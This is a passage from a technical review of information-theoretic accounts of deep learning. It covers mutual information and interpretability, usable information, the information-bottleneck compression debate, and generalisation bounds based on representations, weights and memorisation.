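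A person with the table could translate S back into concepts, but writing down a typical table of this size takes about 19.5 million bits. But if a layer has only 16 possible values, about 44 bits are enough to undo any scrambling. Strong compression can therefore limit how badly a code is scrambled, even though it doesn't make the code readable.

Training is unlikely to produce a random table, because the later layers must be able to use the code. But those layers can add up thousands of weighted activations, so a person may not be able to understand a code that they can use.

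Amjad and Geiger give a small example of the same problem. Their inputs fall into four regions, two for each class, and two networks both separate the classes. The first network's output is above one half for one class and below it for the other. In the second network, each half of the output range contains outputs for both classes, so recovering the label takes a more complex rule. I(X;T) is the same for both networks, and so is I(T;Y).

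They extend the argument to robustness. A third network matches the first on every input that occurs, but its output changes sharply just outside the four regions, so a small distortion of an input can alter its answer. Mutual information depends only on inputs that occur, so it is the same for the first and third networks.

One of their remedies is to fix the decision rule in advance, which makes the measure depend on how the output is decoded. If the rule is to cut the output at one half and the regions are equally likely, the first network provides 1 bit about the label and the second provides none.

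### Information that a given reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. They start from a class V of predictors, which stands for everything that a particular reader could do with the input. A predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to each label y. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average log-loss in the class,

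H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y),

and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without any input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The class must also let the reader ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Take the label that defeats additive models, "exactly one of two fair coins lands heads", known in logic as XOR. Write each coin as 0 or 1. A linear reader computes a score

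z = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c

and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the two cases where Y = 1, the scores add up to a + b + 2c. In the two cases where Y = 0, they add up to the same amount. The reader can't raise the average score for one label without raising it equally for the other. Log-loss is a convex function of the score, so the best choice is a = b = c = 0. Every prediction is then one half and the loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input. The linear reader gets 0 bits.

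A richer reader may also multiply the inputs. The score

z = 20(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½)

is 10 when Y = 1 and −10 when Y = 0, and the average loss is less than 0.0001 bits. Replacing 20 with larger numbers brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, so this reader gets 1 bit.

Now recode the pair of coins. Keep the first value, and replace the second with 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. This step is invertible, so no mutual information changes, but the linear reader now gets everything:

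| Code | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Usable by the linear reader | Usable by the richer reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the two coins | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| the first coin, and whether they differ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The linear reader gained one bit through processing alone, but by the data-processing inequality, processing can't increase mutual information. The inequality assumes a reader who could have done the processing unaided. If V contained every predictor that first recodes the coins and then applies a linear rule, recoding them in advance would gain the reader nothing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much Shannon information about an enemy's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing from it.

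The definition also distinguishes the readable layer from the scrambled one. If all patterns of the 20 units are equally likely and Y is one of the concepts, a linear reader gets 1 bit from the original layer. After a random scrambling, it typically gets about 0.00001 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form.

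Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, provided the class is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded. Usable information can also be measured for a single case, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this value can be negative. If a reader gives the correct label a probability of 50% without the input and 20% with it, the input provides −1.32 bits of usable information.

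### Limits on time and length

Usable information carries no charge for the length of the predictor or the time it takes to run. If V includes lookup tables with a million entries, the scrambled layer is as usable as the original. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, charge for length and limit time. Among all programs P that run within a given time, they take the one that minimises

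length of P + average of −log₂ P(X).

The length of this program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a reader with limited computation can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to that reader. The time limit excludes short programs that would take far too long to run, such as one that plays chess by trying every continuation.

Computation can make data look random to an observer with limited computing time. For example, a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million digits. The Shannon entropy of those digits is at most 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer restricted to polynomial time, the output of such generators has almost maximal entropy and almost no structure.

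The form of the data also affects what a network learns. In one experiment, networks trained on chess games written in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same Shannon information, but with enough computation, the networks that saw the board first found more structure and later judged positions better. In small colour images, more than 99% of the information looked random, which fits the bottleneck theorists' hope that most of a photograph is detail a network can discard.

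Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, and it doesn't measure transparency. In one test, networks predicted the state of a row of cells after many steps of a simple rule. Networks with little computation learned a growing catalogue of moving patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, a network that worked through the steps one by one did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. A person might find either the catalogue or the rule more illuminating, and epiplexity doesn't measure which. The estimates are also rough, because trained networks stand in for all possible programs, and one of the two estimation methods typically gives values several times higher than the other. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little computation and could train a network directly.

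*Interpretive Efficiency* (Katende, 2025) explicitly addresses interpretability, scoring a representation Z by the share of task-relevant information that passes through it. When the underlying quantity tracks mutual information, the score stays within constant factors of I(Z;Y)/I(X;Y), apart from an error term. But under one of Katende's axioms, a representation computed from another can never score higher than the original. A readable code and its scrambled version can each be computed from the other, so they must score the same. The raw input must also score at least as high as any explanation derived from it.

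### Choosing the reader

Every fix to mutual information that escapes the scrambling argument specifies a reader, and the result is only as good as that choice. In medical and other imaging, the reader may be a known machine. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) rates images by how much information a stated class of imperfect classifiers could extract from them. For transparency, the reader is a person, and nobody has a list of the predictors a person can apply.

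Researchers often use linear readers because they are easy to train. However, a linear reader can add up a thousand weighted activations, which no person can do mentally, but can't apply the rule "exactly one of the two", which a child can follow. The original problem returns if the class of readers is so rich that it includes networks as powerful as the one under study, because nearly all the information in a layer then counts as usable.

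The definition also assumes that the reader has already found the best predictor in the class. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose signals both have 1 bit of usable information for the same class, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. Similarly, a person might be able to apply the rule that decodes a layer but never discover it. Measuring that difficulty would require recording how many examples people need before they can read the layer, as well as how many bits are available to them once they can.

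## Whether compressed representations explain generalisation

Mutual information may help to explain why deep networks predict well on new data, even if it reveals little about how readable a layer is. The bottleneck explanation claims that networks compress their inputs during training, that networks that compress more generalise better, and that compression is the reason they do. Researchers can show that compression happens by tracking one network through training. To show that it accompanies good generalisation, they must compare many networks, and to show that it is the cause, they need an experiment that changes compression and little else.

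### Two phases in a small network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 evidence came from small networks with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The networks learned to sort 4,096 synthetic inputs into two equal classes, with no added penalty for complexity. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer throughout training by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 bins. Averaged over 50 networks, both quantities rose at first, and I(X;T) then fell slowly for most of the remaining training.

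Compression did not always go with good generalisation, even in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original experiments, which Alomrani (2021) describes in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*. Networks trained on 85% of the inputs compressed for a long time and kept their information about the label. Networks trained on 5%, or about 205 examples, had a shorter compression phase and lost information about the label during it, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed to overfitting.

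Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also compared networks with one to six hidden layers, and took the results as a sign that extra layers speed up compression. The deeper networks finished fitting sooner and ended with more information about the label.

They attributed compression to the randomness of the batches. As evidence, they tracked the gradients, the weight changes computed from each batch, and reported that compression began when the variation between batches overtook the average gradient. Alomrani objects that no derivation connects this change in the gradients to compression, and that researchers had long seen the same change. The match in timing is weak evidence, since both events could simply occur when the error stops falling quickly.

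### ReLU networks and the dispute over estimators

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output has no upper limit. They used 100 bins, reaching up to the largest activation seen in training, and found no compression phase. They attributed the original result to the flat ends of the tanh curve, which put many activations in the same bins. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that the ReLU networks still generalised well.

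*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts the argument, which took place publicly on the website where reviewers were assessing Saxe and colleagues' paper. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators, one that places a smooth bump around each data point and one that uses distances between neighbouring points, and still found no compression. Another group then applied a new estimator to Saxe and colleagues' ReLU example and saw both phases.

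Further experiments didn't settle the matter. Of 21 studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list from Geiger's review, six observed a compression phase, six did not and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the six that did not.

### Exact information in quantised networks

Lorenzen and colleagues calculated I(X;T) without an estimator. During training, they rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced values (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. The later layers receive only the rounded values, so counting how often each pattern occurs gives I(X;T) exactly. Binning activations after the network has run, by contrast, discards differences that the later layers still use.

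They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 data. With tanh units, the last hidden layer compressed, while the earlier ones kept nearly all their information throughout. With ReLUs, no hidden layer compressed. The output layer compressed in both cases, but one would expect this of almost any classifier that becomes confident. As its output probabilities approach 0 or 1, they round to two values, which hold at most 1 bit.

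On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ReLU networks whose hidden layers narrowed to two neurons showed slight compression but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and exact measurement found no compression in their hidden layers, which kept the maximum possible information throughout training. This is because four 8-bit neurons have over four billion possible patterns, enough to give almost every one of MNIST's 70,000 images its own, whereas two have only 65,536.

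Both sides were partly right, because compression in the last tanh layer was not an artefact of binning, but ReLU networks can learn the same task without it. However, these exact values come from 8-bit networks, and ordinary 32-bit networks lost almost no information between layers. Networks with 4-bit activations produced plots similar to the binned ones but fitted the data less well, which suggests that the binned estimates miss differences a network needs.

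### A conjectured bound and an encoder that memorises

These experiments concern whether compression happens. For the link to generalisation, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured a bound in 2019. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

generalisation gap ≤ √{[2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2n}.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, n is 50,000 and δ is 5%. A layer that keeps 10 bits about its input then has a generalisation gap of at most about 10 percentage points. Each extra bit multiplies this bound by about √2, so at 17 bits it exceeds 100 points and is no longer informative. Alemi and colleagues' ImageNet network kept about 45 bits per image, so an informative bound would require more than ten trillion training images.

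*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also describes a logical flaw in the conjecture. The conjecture treats the encoder, the part of the network that computes T, as fixed before the training data is collected, but in practice training shapes the encoder too. In 2020, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which a learned encoder overfits the training data although I(X;T) is small.

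Compressing T is not sufficient for generalisation, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, unrelated to the inputs, and there are so many possible inputs that a new one almost never repeats an old one. The encoder stores the training set as a table, and its output T is the recorded label for any input in the table and 0 for every other input. On new data T is almost always 0, so I(X;T) is close to zero and the conjectured limit on the generalisation gap for 50,000 examples is about 0.7 points. But the network makes no errors on the training data and is wrong half the time on new data, a gap of 50 points.

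### Adding what the encoder holds about its training set

Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a second quantity. Write φ for the encoder and S for the training set. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, their main theorem is

generalisation gap ≲ √{[I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)] / n}.

The first term is the information T keeps about the input beyond what it reveals about the label:

I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

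If T keeps everything about the label, the first term is the same excess that limits nuisance information in Achille and Soatto's theorem. The second term is how much information the trained encoder contains about its training examples. For the encoder that memorises 50,000 coin tosses, the second term is at least 50,000 bits, so the limit rises to 100 points and no longer contradicts the result.

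The proof begins with a fixed encoder. Nearly all the probability falls on a limited set of typical values of T, whose number grows like 2^I(X;T|Y). The proof uses the logarithm of that number, so I(X;T|Y) appears in the formula directly rather than as an exponent. For a learned encoder, Kawaguchi and colleagues construct a list of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders that very probably includes the one training will produce. They apply the fixed-encoder result to every encoder on the list, which brings the logarithm of the list's length, about I(φ;S), into the formula.

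The theorem holds for every layer, so the layer with the lowest total gives the tightest bound. A deeper layer usually keeps less information about the input, but its encoder contains more weights that can store training data. The bound also allows binned activations, which keep the information finite, but it adds a penalty for any change binning makes to the loss. Wider bins lower the first term and raise the penalty, so an analyst can't improve the bound just by widening the bins.

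Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that limiting this information is one way to control the generalisation gap, "although it is not the only or necessary way". A low upper limit on the gap ensures that the gap is small, but the gap can also be small when the limit is high.

The omitted constants are a more serious problem. They stabilise as n grows if the set of possible inputs stays fixed, but real data sets contain only a tiny share of them. Suppose each input is 40 random bits and the labels are again coin tosses. The theorem counts the raw input as a layer, and that layer's encoder stores nothing about the training set, so the terms in the formula give √(40/50,000), or about 3 points. A network that memorises the labels in its later layers still has a gap of 50 points, so the omitted constants must account for the rest.

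Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) make a related criticism in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. An older bound based on I(X;T) contains a term that grows with the number of possible representations, and in realistic settings this term far outweighs the others. They argue that Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound has similar shortcomings. They also cite evidence that generalisation depends on how tightly activations cluster, which mutual information doesn't measure. Finally, they object that I(X;T) can be infinite and that scrambling a code doesn't change it.

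They replace mutual information with a description length. Take the n training inputs and n new ones, and mix them so that nobody can tell which are which. Then count the bits needed to describe the representations of all 2n inputs, using a code fixed in advance. For K classes, one form of their bound on the average gap is

2 √{[2 × description length + K + 2] / n}.

A network that treats its training examples differently from new ones needs a long description, because the code has to record which inputs the network treats differently. The bound therefore detects memorisation without a separate term for the encoder. It also stays finite when the representation is continuous and noiseless. However, finding a short code for a large network's representations is hard.

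Information loss also appears in newer theory, but as one factor among several. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) derives bounds on generalisation error that depend on the information lost in irreversible steps, the largest possible loss and the uncertainty that links features to labels.

### Correlations across 540 networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested whether their quantities track the gap in practice. They trained 540 residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, on 15,000 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks differed in architecture, batch size, random starting point, training sample and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

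The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings match.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;T), lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Information about the training set in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
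| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The combined measure is the best on both counts, and the theorem prescribes taking the lowest layer. But it ranks the networks only slightly better than the average of I(X;T) does, at 0.86 against 0.85. The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of quantity. Averaging the combined measure over layers instead lowers its Pearson correlation to 0.28.

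All of these values depend on estimates. Kawaguchi and colleagues added noise to the activations for the analysis, and used bell curves to approximate the range of weights that training might have produced. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that retained information and the gap are correlated in this family of networks. They don't show that one causes the other, because settings such as weight decay could affect both.

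### Compression redefined as synergy

Westphal and colleagues respond to the ReLU results by changing what counts as compression. They use synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. The earlier label "exactly one of two coins lands heads" is fully synergistic. They argue that learning should maximise

I(Z;Y) − (1/2βN) Σ [I(Xᵢ;Q) + I(X₋ᵢ;Q)],

where Z is the network's output, Xᵢ is one of N input features and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is built from the outputs and labels in a way that gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce.

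Suppose Q is the label and β is 1. For the two-coin label, every term in the sum is zero. If the label instead copies the first coin, the penalty is half a bit, because that coin alone determines the label. The penalty therefore falls as the outputs depend more on combinations of inputs.

Westphal and colleagues trained networks with ordinary loss functions, rather than to maximise this expression, and tracked its two parts during training. With this measure, a compression phase appeared for all five activation functions tested, including tanh and ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed one only for tanh. The new penalty describes how outputs depend on inputs and contains no hidden layer, so it can fall while I(X;T) stays constant. The result therefore does not reverse Saxe and colleagues' finding.

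The main results also rely on binning. When Westphal and colleagues switched to an estimator that places smooth bumps around the data, the pattern held for the five activation functions but disappeared for residual networks on CIFAR-10. With a third estimator, neither the residual networks nor a language model gave interpretable results.

The binned results for residual networks also rest on too few images. Westphal and colleagues used 5,000 images, summarised each by 50 numbers and divided the range of each number into 30 bins. Even with one number left out, there are 30^49 possible cells, so nearly every image has a cell to itself. The estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) is then close to the entropy of Q, whatever the network has learned about combinations of inputs.

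A separate experiment links synergy to generalisation. Westphal and colleagues trained residual networks of eight depths on randomly cropped and flipped images. For each network, they trained a second network to predict the first's outputs from the original images. The harder this was, the more those outputs depended on the particular crop or flip, which they treat as a sign of synergy. This measure correlated with the generalisation gap at −0.79. The result is suggestive, but depth varied along with synergy and could explain it.

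### Language models on the information plane

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, tested the two-phase prediction on large language models. They used 10,000 samples of web text to study OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the surrounding text first rose, then information about the input fell slowly while information about the following text held steady. The change came when the loss began to level off, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had predicted.

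The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase and then wavered without compressing much. Size is not the only factor. In the older Pythia family, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did compress, after seeing less than a tenth as much text as the small OLMo2 model. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information when training ended.

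What these curves measure depends on the "soft entropy" estimator, which works in four steps:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions, and turn the similarities into 100 probabilities.
3. Average the probabilities over all tokens (words or parts of words) and compute the entropy. Do the same for the occurrences of each token separately.
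4. Subtract the average entropy for single tokens from the overall entropy.

For each layer, Conklin and colleagues measure the mutual information between the token and one of the 100 directions, drawn at random with the probabilities from the second step. They average the result over layers and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. The draw depends on the token only through the activations, so by the data-processing inequality, each layer's unscaled figure can't exceed the information the layer holds about the token in that sample.

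The estimate may be far too low, however. One hundred directions can convey at most 6.6 bits, and in the largest model they capture 100 of the 5,120 dimensions in each layer. A falling estimate means that different tokens have become harder to tell apart by their average position among these directions, so the estimate, like binning, measures clustering. The two-phase pattern still appeared when Conklin and colleagues used 50 directions instead of 100, and when they used two other sets of text.

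The definition of the input matters even more. A language model's actual input is the entire preceding text, but almost every long passage is unique, so nobody can estimate probabilities for each one. In most of their results, Conklin and colleagues therefore use the current token as the input and the next token as the output. A model could lower its measured information about the input by discarding information about the current token while storing more about earlier ones. Their other results are consistent with this, since the better-performing models held a smaller share of their information about the current token and a larger share about its neighbours.

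They also tried contexts of two, three and four tokens. Two phases appeared each time, but with three or four tokens, information about the output fell along with information about the input. The four-token estimates were noisy, because few four-token sequences recur.

Approximating X by the current token weakens the claim that training approaches an optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues define the optimum as the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), which is looser than the true bottleneck curve. The data-processing inequality guarantees that no model can cross this line when X is the whole preceding text, but not when X is only the current token. If the next word depends on the word before the current one, a layer can store that earlier word and carry more information about the next word than about the current one. Being close to the line therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept only what it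 needs.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They report Spearman correlations with the combined score:

| Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
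| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

The first and third rows support the bottleneck view, because the better models kept less information about the current token, both in total and relative to the information they held about the next one. This ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions (correlation 0.07).

The strongest result concerns preference information, which measures how well a model's activations distinguish replies that people preferred from replies they rejected. This is information that the model has kept, so the result is not evidence about compression. The preferred replies are often the more correct ones, so a more capable model may distinguish them better because it recognises correct answers. Models from the same family also share data and training methods, so the 47 results are less independent than they look.

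These scores measure accuracy, not the generalisation gap. Language models often see each training text only once, so their loss during training is already close to their loss on new text. The gap is therefore small, and bounds on it don't explain why some models predict and reason better than others.

### What a layer allows a decoder to recover

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) trained linear decoders on image classifiers instead of estimating mutual information. For each convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across an image, a decoder reconstructs patches of the layer's input from its output. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. This is a form of usable information because it counts only what a linear decoder can extract.

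In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the score fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Much of this fall comes from the networks' design, because a layer that compresses varied patches into few channels will lose detail even with random weights.

To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while leaving its input unchanged. They tested the nine ImageNet networks and four networks trained on smaller images. On average, trained layers allowed less recovery than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, but the differences were mostly small. They ranged from 10 percentage points less in AlexNet to 4 points more in one residual network. In four networks the difference was below 1 point, which is within the error from the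 choice of decoder.

Training also had opposing effects within the same layer. Giving a random layer the directions that the trained weights respond to raised recovery in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying how strongly the trained weights respond along each direction, or how often each unit is active, lowered recovery in all 13. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to discard input, although a decoder that can only add up activations may miss information stored in a more complex form. The study did not compare recovery with accuracy or the generalisation gap, so it is evidence only about whether compression happens.

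### Changing compression directly

Training with an explicit bottleneck comes closest to testing whether compression causes better generalisation, because the experimenter sets the strength of compression. Alemi and colleagues' version reduced errors on MNIST but was slightly less accurate than the original network on ImageNet. Even the gain on MNIST may not be due to compression alone, since their method also adds noise to the activations, which can reduce overfitting in other ways.

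Kawaguchi and colleagues held compression nearly constant. They trained 216 small networks to sort points on a plane into five classes, and constrained an estimate of I(X;T) to about half its unconstrained level. The generalisation gap still varied. Their combined measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap, compared with 0.38 for I(X;T|Y) alone, as measured by a second estimator that the constraint did not fix. Neither measure therefore accounted for most of the variation in the gap.

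Invertible networks show that hidden layers need not compress their input. The input can be reconstructed exactly from any hidden layer, whatever the weights are, so I(X;T) stays at its maximum throughout training. Alomrani notes that such networks matched the best results of their time on standard benchmarks. They discard information about the image only in the final step, where every classifier has to reduce its input to a label.

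## Whether information stored in the weights explains generalisation

If hidden layers can keep everything about their inputs and the network still generalises, the explanation may lie in the weights. A network that memorises its training labels has to store them in its weights. If the weights W contain no information about the training set S, the network can't have overfitted it. Most networks fall between these extremes, and several theorems bound their generalisation gap using the mutual information I(S;W).

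### A bound from the weights

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for n independent training examples

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

Here I(S;W) is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and σ limits how widely a fixed model's loss varies between examples. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, σ can be 1/2. With 50,000 examples and 500 nats, the gap is at most √(500/100,000), or about 0.07.

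The proof compares real training with a mismatched case, in which the weights come from a separate training set. In the mismatched case S is new data, so the average loss on S is the loss on new data. In the real case it is the training loss. The gap is therefore the difference between two averages of the same quantity. I(S;W) is the KL divergence from the real pairs of S and W to the mismatched ones, and a standard inequality limits how far an average can shift for a given divergence. For every number λ,

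I(S;W) ≥ λ × gap − λ²σ²/2n.

The last term is small for large n because an average of many independent losses is rarely far from its mean. The right-hand side is largest at λ = n × gap/σ², where it equals n × gap²/(2σ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

Measuring the information in the weights does reveal memorisation. If a network has memorised 50,000 coin tosses as labels, its weights hold at least 34,700 nats of information about them, so the bound on the generalisation gap is at least 0.59, while the true gap is 0.5. With 50,000 examples, the bound becomes uninformative at 100,000 nats, or 2.9 bits per example.

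Since a small gap doesn't guarantee accuracy, Xu and Raginsky look for methods that balance fit against information. One is the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights w at random with probability proportional to

Q(w) exp(−γ × training loss),

where Q is a distribution fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1 its expected gap is at most γ/2n. A larger γ fits the training data better and weakens the guarantee.

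### Infinite information and a repair

Ordinary training often makes I(S;W) infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that this happens when training is deterministic and both data and weights are continuous. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem to single data points, which can each carry infinite information. Even the average of continuous data contains infinite information about them. Rounding makes the information finite but not necessarily small. A million 32-bit weights can hold 32 million bits, while the bound for 50,000 examples is informative only below about 144,000 bits.

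Steinke and Zakynthinou's repair is to ask whether the weights reveal which of two examples the network trained on. They draw n pairs of examples and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member joins the training set. If U stands for the n coin tosses, the conditional mutual information is

CMI = I(W;U | all the pairs).

It can't exceed n bits. A learner that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of k bits, however many digits each example has. For losses between 0 and 1, with CMI in nats,

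|expected gap| ≤ √(2 × CMI / n).

If the weights reveal 500 of 50,000 examples, the generalisation gap is at most about 0.12. For a learner with no training loss, a sharper bound limits the loss on new data to 3 × CMI/n, which is about 0.02 here.

### Learners that have to remember

These bounds would explain good generalisation if successful learners kept little information about their data, but on some problems they can't. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, studies learners that choose a point with d coordinates to minimise an average of convex losses. Good methods can solve such problems with a number of examples that does not depend on d. Livni proves that for every accurate learner there is some data distribution on which the information its output holds about the examples must grow with d, unless the number of examples also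 grows with d.

The hard case is easy to learn. The loss is the squared distance between the chosen point and a data point, so the best choice is the mean of the distribution. If a learner's training loss on n examples is within about 1/n of the best possible, Livni's minimum in d dimensions is of the order of d/n, ignoring logarithms. Xu and Raginsky's bound is then at least about √d/n, whereas the true gap is at most about 1/√n for every d. With 1,000 examples and a million dimensions, and leaving out constants, the bound is at least 1 and the true gap is at most 0.03. According to *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), in enough dimensions there is also a problem on which the CMI bound becomes vacuous for every learner that needs as few examples as possible.

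Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, show that learners may even have to store details that are irrelevant to the task. They construct tasks whose data come from many small groups, many of which have only one example in the training set. With n training examples of d bits each, every nearly optimal learner on these tasks must keep a constant fraction of all nd bits. This count excludes information the model holds about the task itself.

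Suppose each group fixes 100 of 1,000 digits and leaves the others to chance. A learner with one example can't tell which digits are fixed. A new member of the group will agree with that example in about 550 positions, and an unrelated string in about 500, give or take 16, so comparing all the digits usually gives the right answer. If the learner kept only 50 digits, it would expect about 27 or 28 agreements for a member and 25 for an unrelated string, give or take 3.5, and would often be wrong.

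Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extend this to groups with several examples. To recognise a fresh member of a group, a model needs some minimum amount of information about it, and all of that has to come through the training set. A strong data-processing inequality states how much is lost on the way: at most a fraction ρ of what the model stores about its training examples can be information about the fresh one. The model must therefore store at least 1/ρ times the minimum. After subtracting what the model has learnt about the group as a whole, Feldman and colleagues find that it must memorise on the order of

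d/n bits

when the group is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with n examples. Ten examples instead of one reduce the requirement about tenfold. For groups with fixed digits it falls much faster, in proportion to d/4ⁿ, because digits that vary between examples are clearly irrelevant.

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many such problems, since much of their training text concerns subjects that come up only a few times. They cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.85% of the training data from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The theorems use idealised groups, and Brown and colleagues assume that these groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images.

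Necessary memorisation can also make a model opaque even when the world it models is simple. Brown and colleagues show that for some of their tasks an exponentially smaller model would be enough if there were sufficient data. The underlying rule is short, but a learner with few examples can't find it and needs a large model to be accurate. An exact description of that model has to include the irrelevant details it memorised.

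### Measuring only the losses

In the paired set-up, one might avoid the lower bounds by measuring the information in the differences between a model's losses on the two members of each pair, instead of the information in the weights. These differences are enough to calculate the gap, and by the data-processing inequality they contain no more information about the coin tosses than the weights do.

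Yueksel's *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (October 2026) proves that standard information-based bounds don't explain generalisation for one class of learners. On the worst distribution in a family, the loss differences of every accurate learner reveal on the order of n bits about the training set, where n is the number of training examples. Bounds based on this information therefore can't shrink to zero as n grows, even though the generalisation gap does, at a rate of at most order 1/√n.

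The information can be large even when the generalisation gap is small. Suppose the loss is always 0.001 lower on the training member of each pair. The sign of the difference then reveals every coin toss, so the information is n bits and the standard bound exceeds 1, but the gap is only 0.001. The bound is loose because it allows for differences as large as the whole range of the loss, while the actual differences are tiny. Yueksel shows that scaling the bound by the typical size of the differences usually brings it down to the order of the gap. However, that typical size is already an upper limit on the gap of the same order, and can be derived without information theory.

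The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as the logistic loss, with or without a suitable penalty on large weights. It assumes that the data have independent coordinates, at least 32 times as many as there are examples, and that the learner is accurate on the whole family of distributions while using about as few examples as possible. The proven constant is very small, about 0.0004 bits per pair in one case, so the result is about how the information grows. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but a theory that fails for linear predictors can hardly be a general explanation of why learning works.

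### Charging for a model by its code

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid estimating mutual information. Before seeing the data, an analyst fixes a distribution Q over possible weights, called the prior. Training produces a second distribution P, which may be concentrated on a single network. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, and for losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most roughly

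√{[D(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n},

leaving out a small logarithmic term. For a single network w, the divergence is −ln Q(w), which is the length in nats of a code for w. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use this as their starting point. With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, a network with a 1,000-bit code has a gap of at most 0.08, and one with a 10,000-bit code a gap of at most 0.26. A million weights at 32 bits each give a limit of about 15, which is useless.

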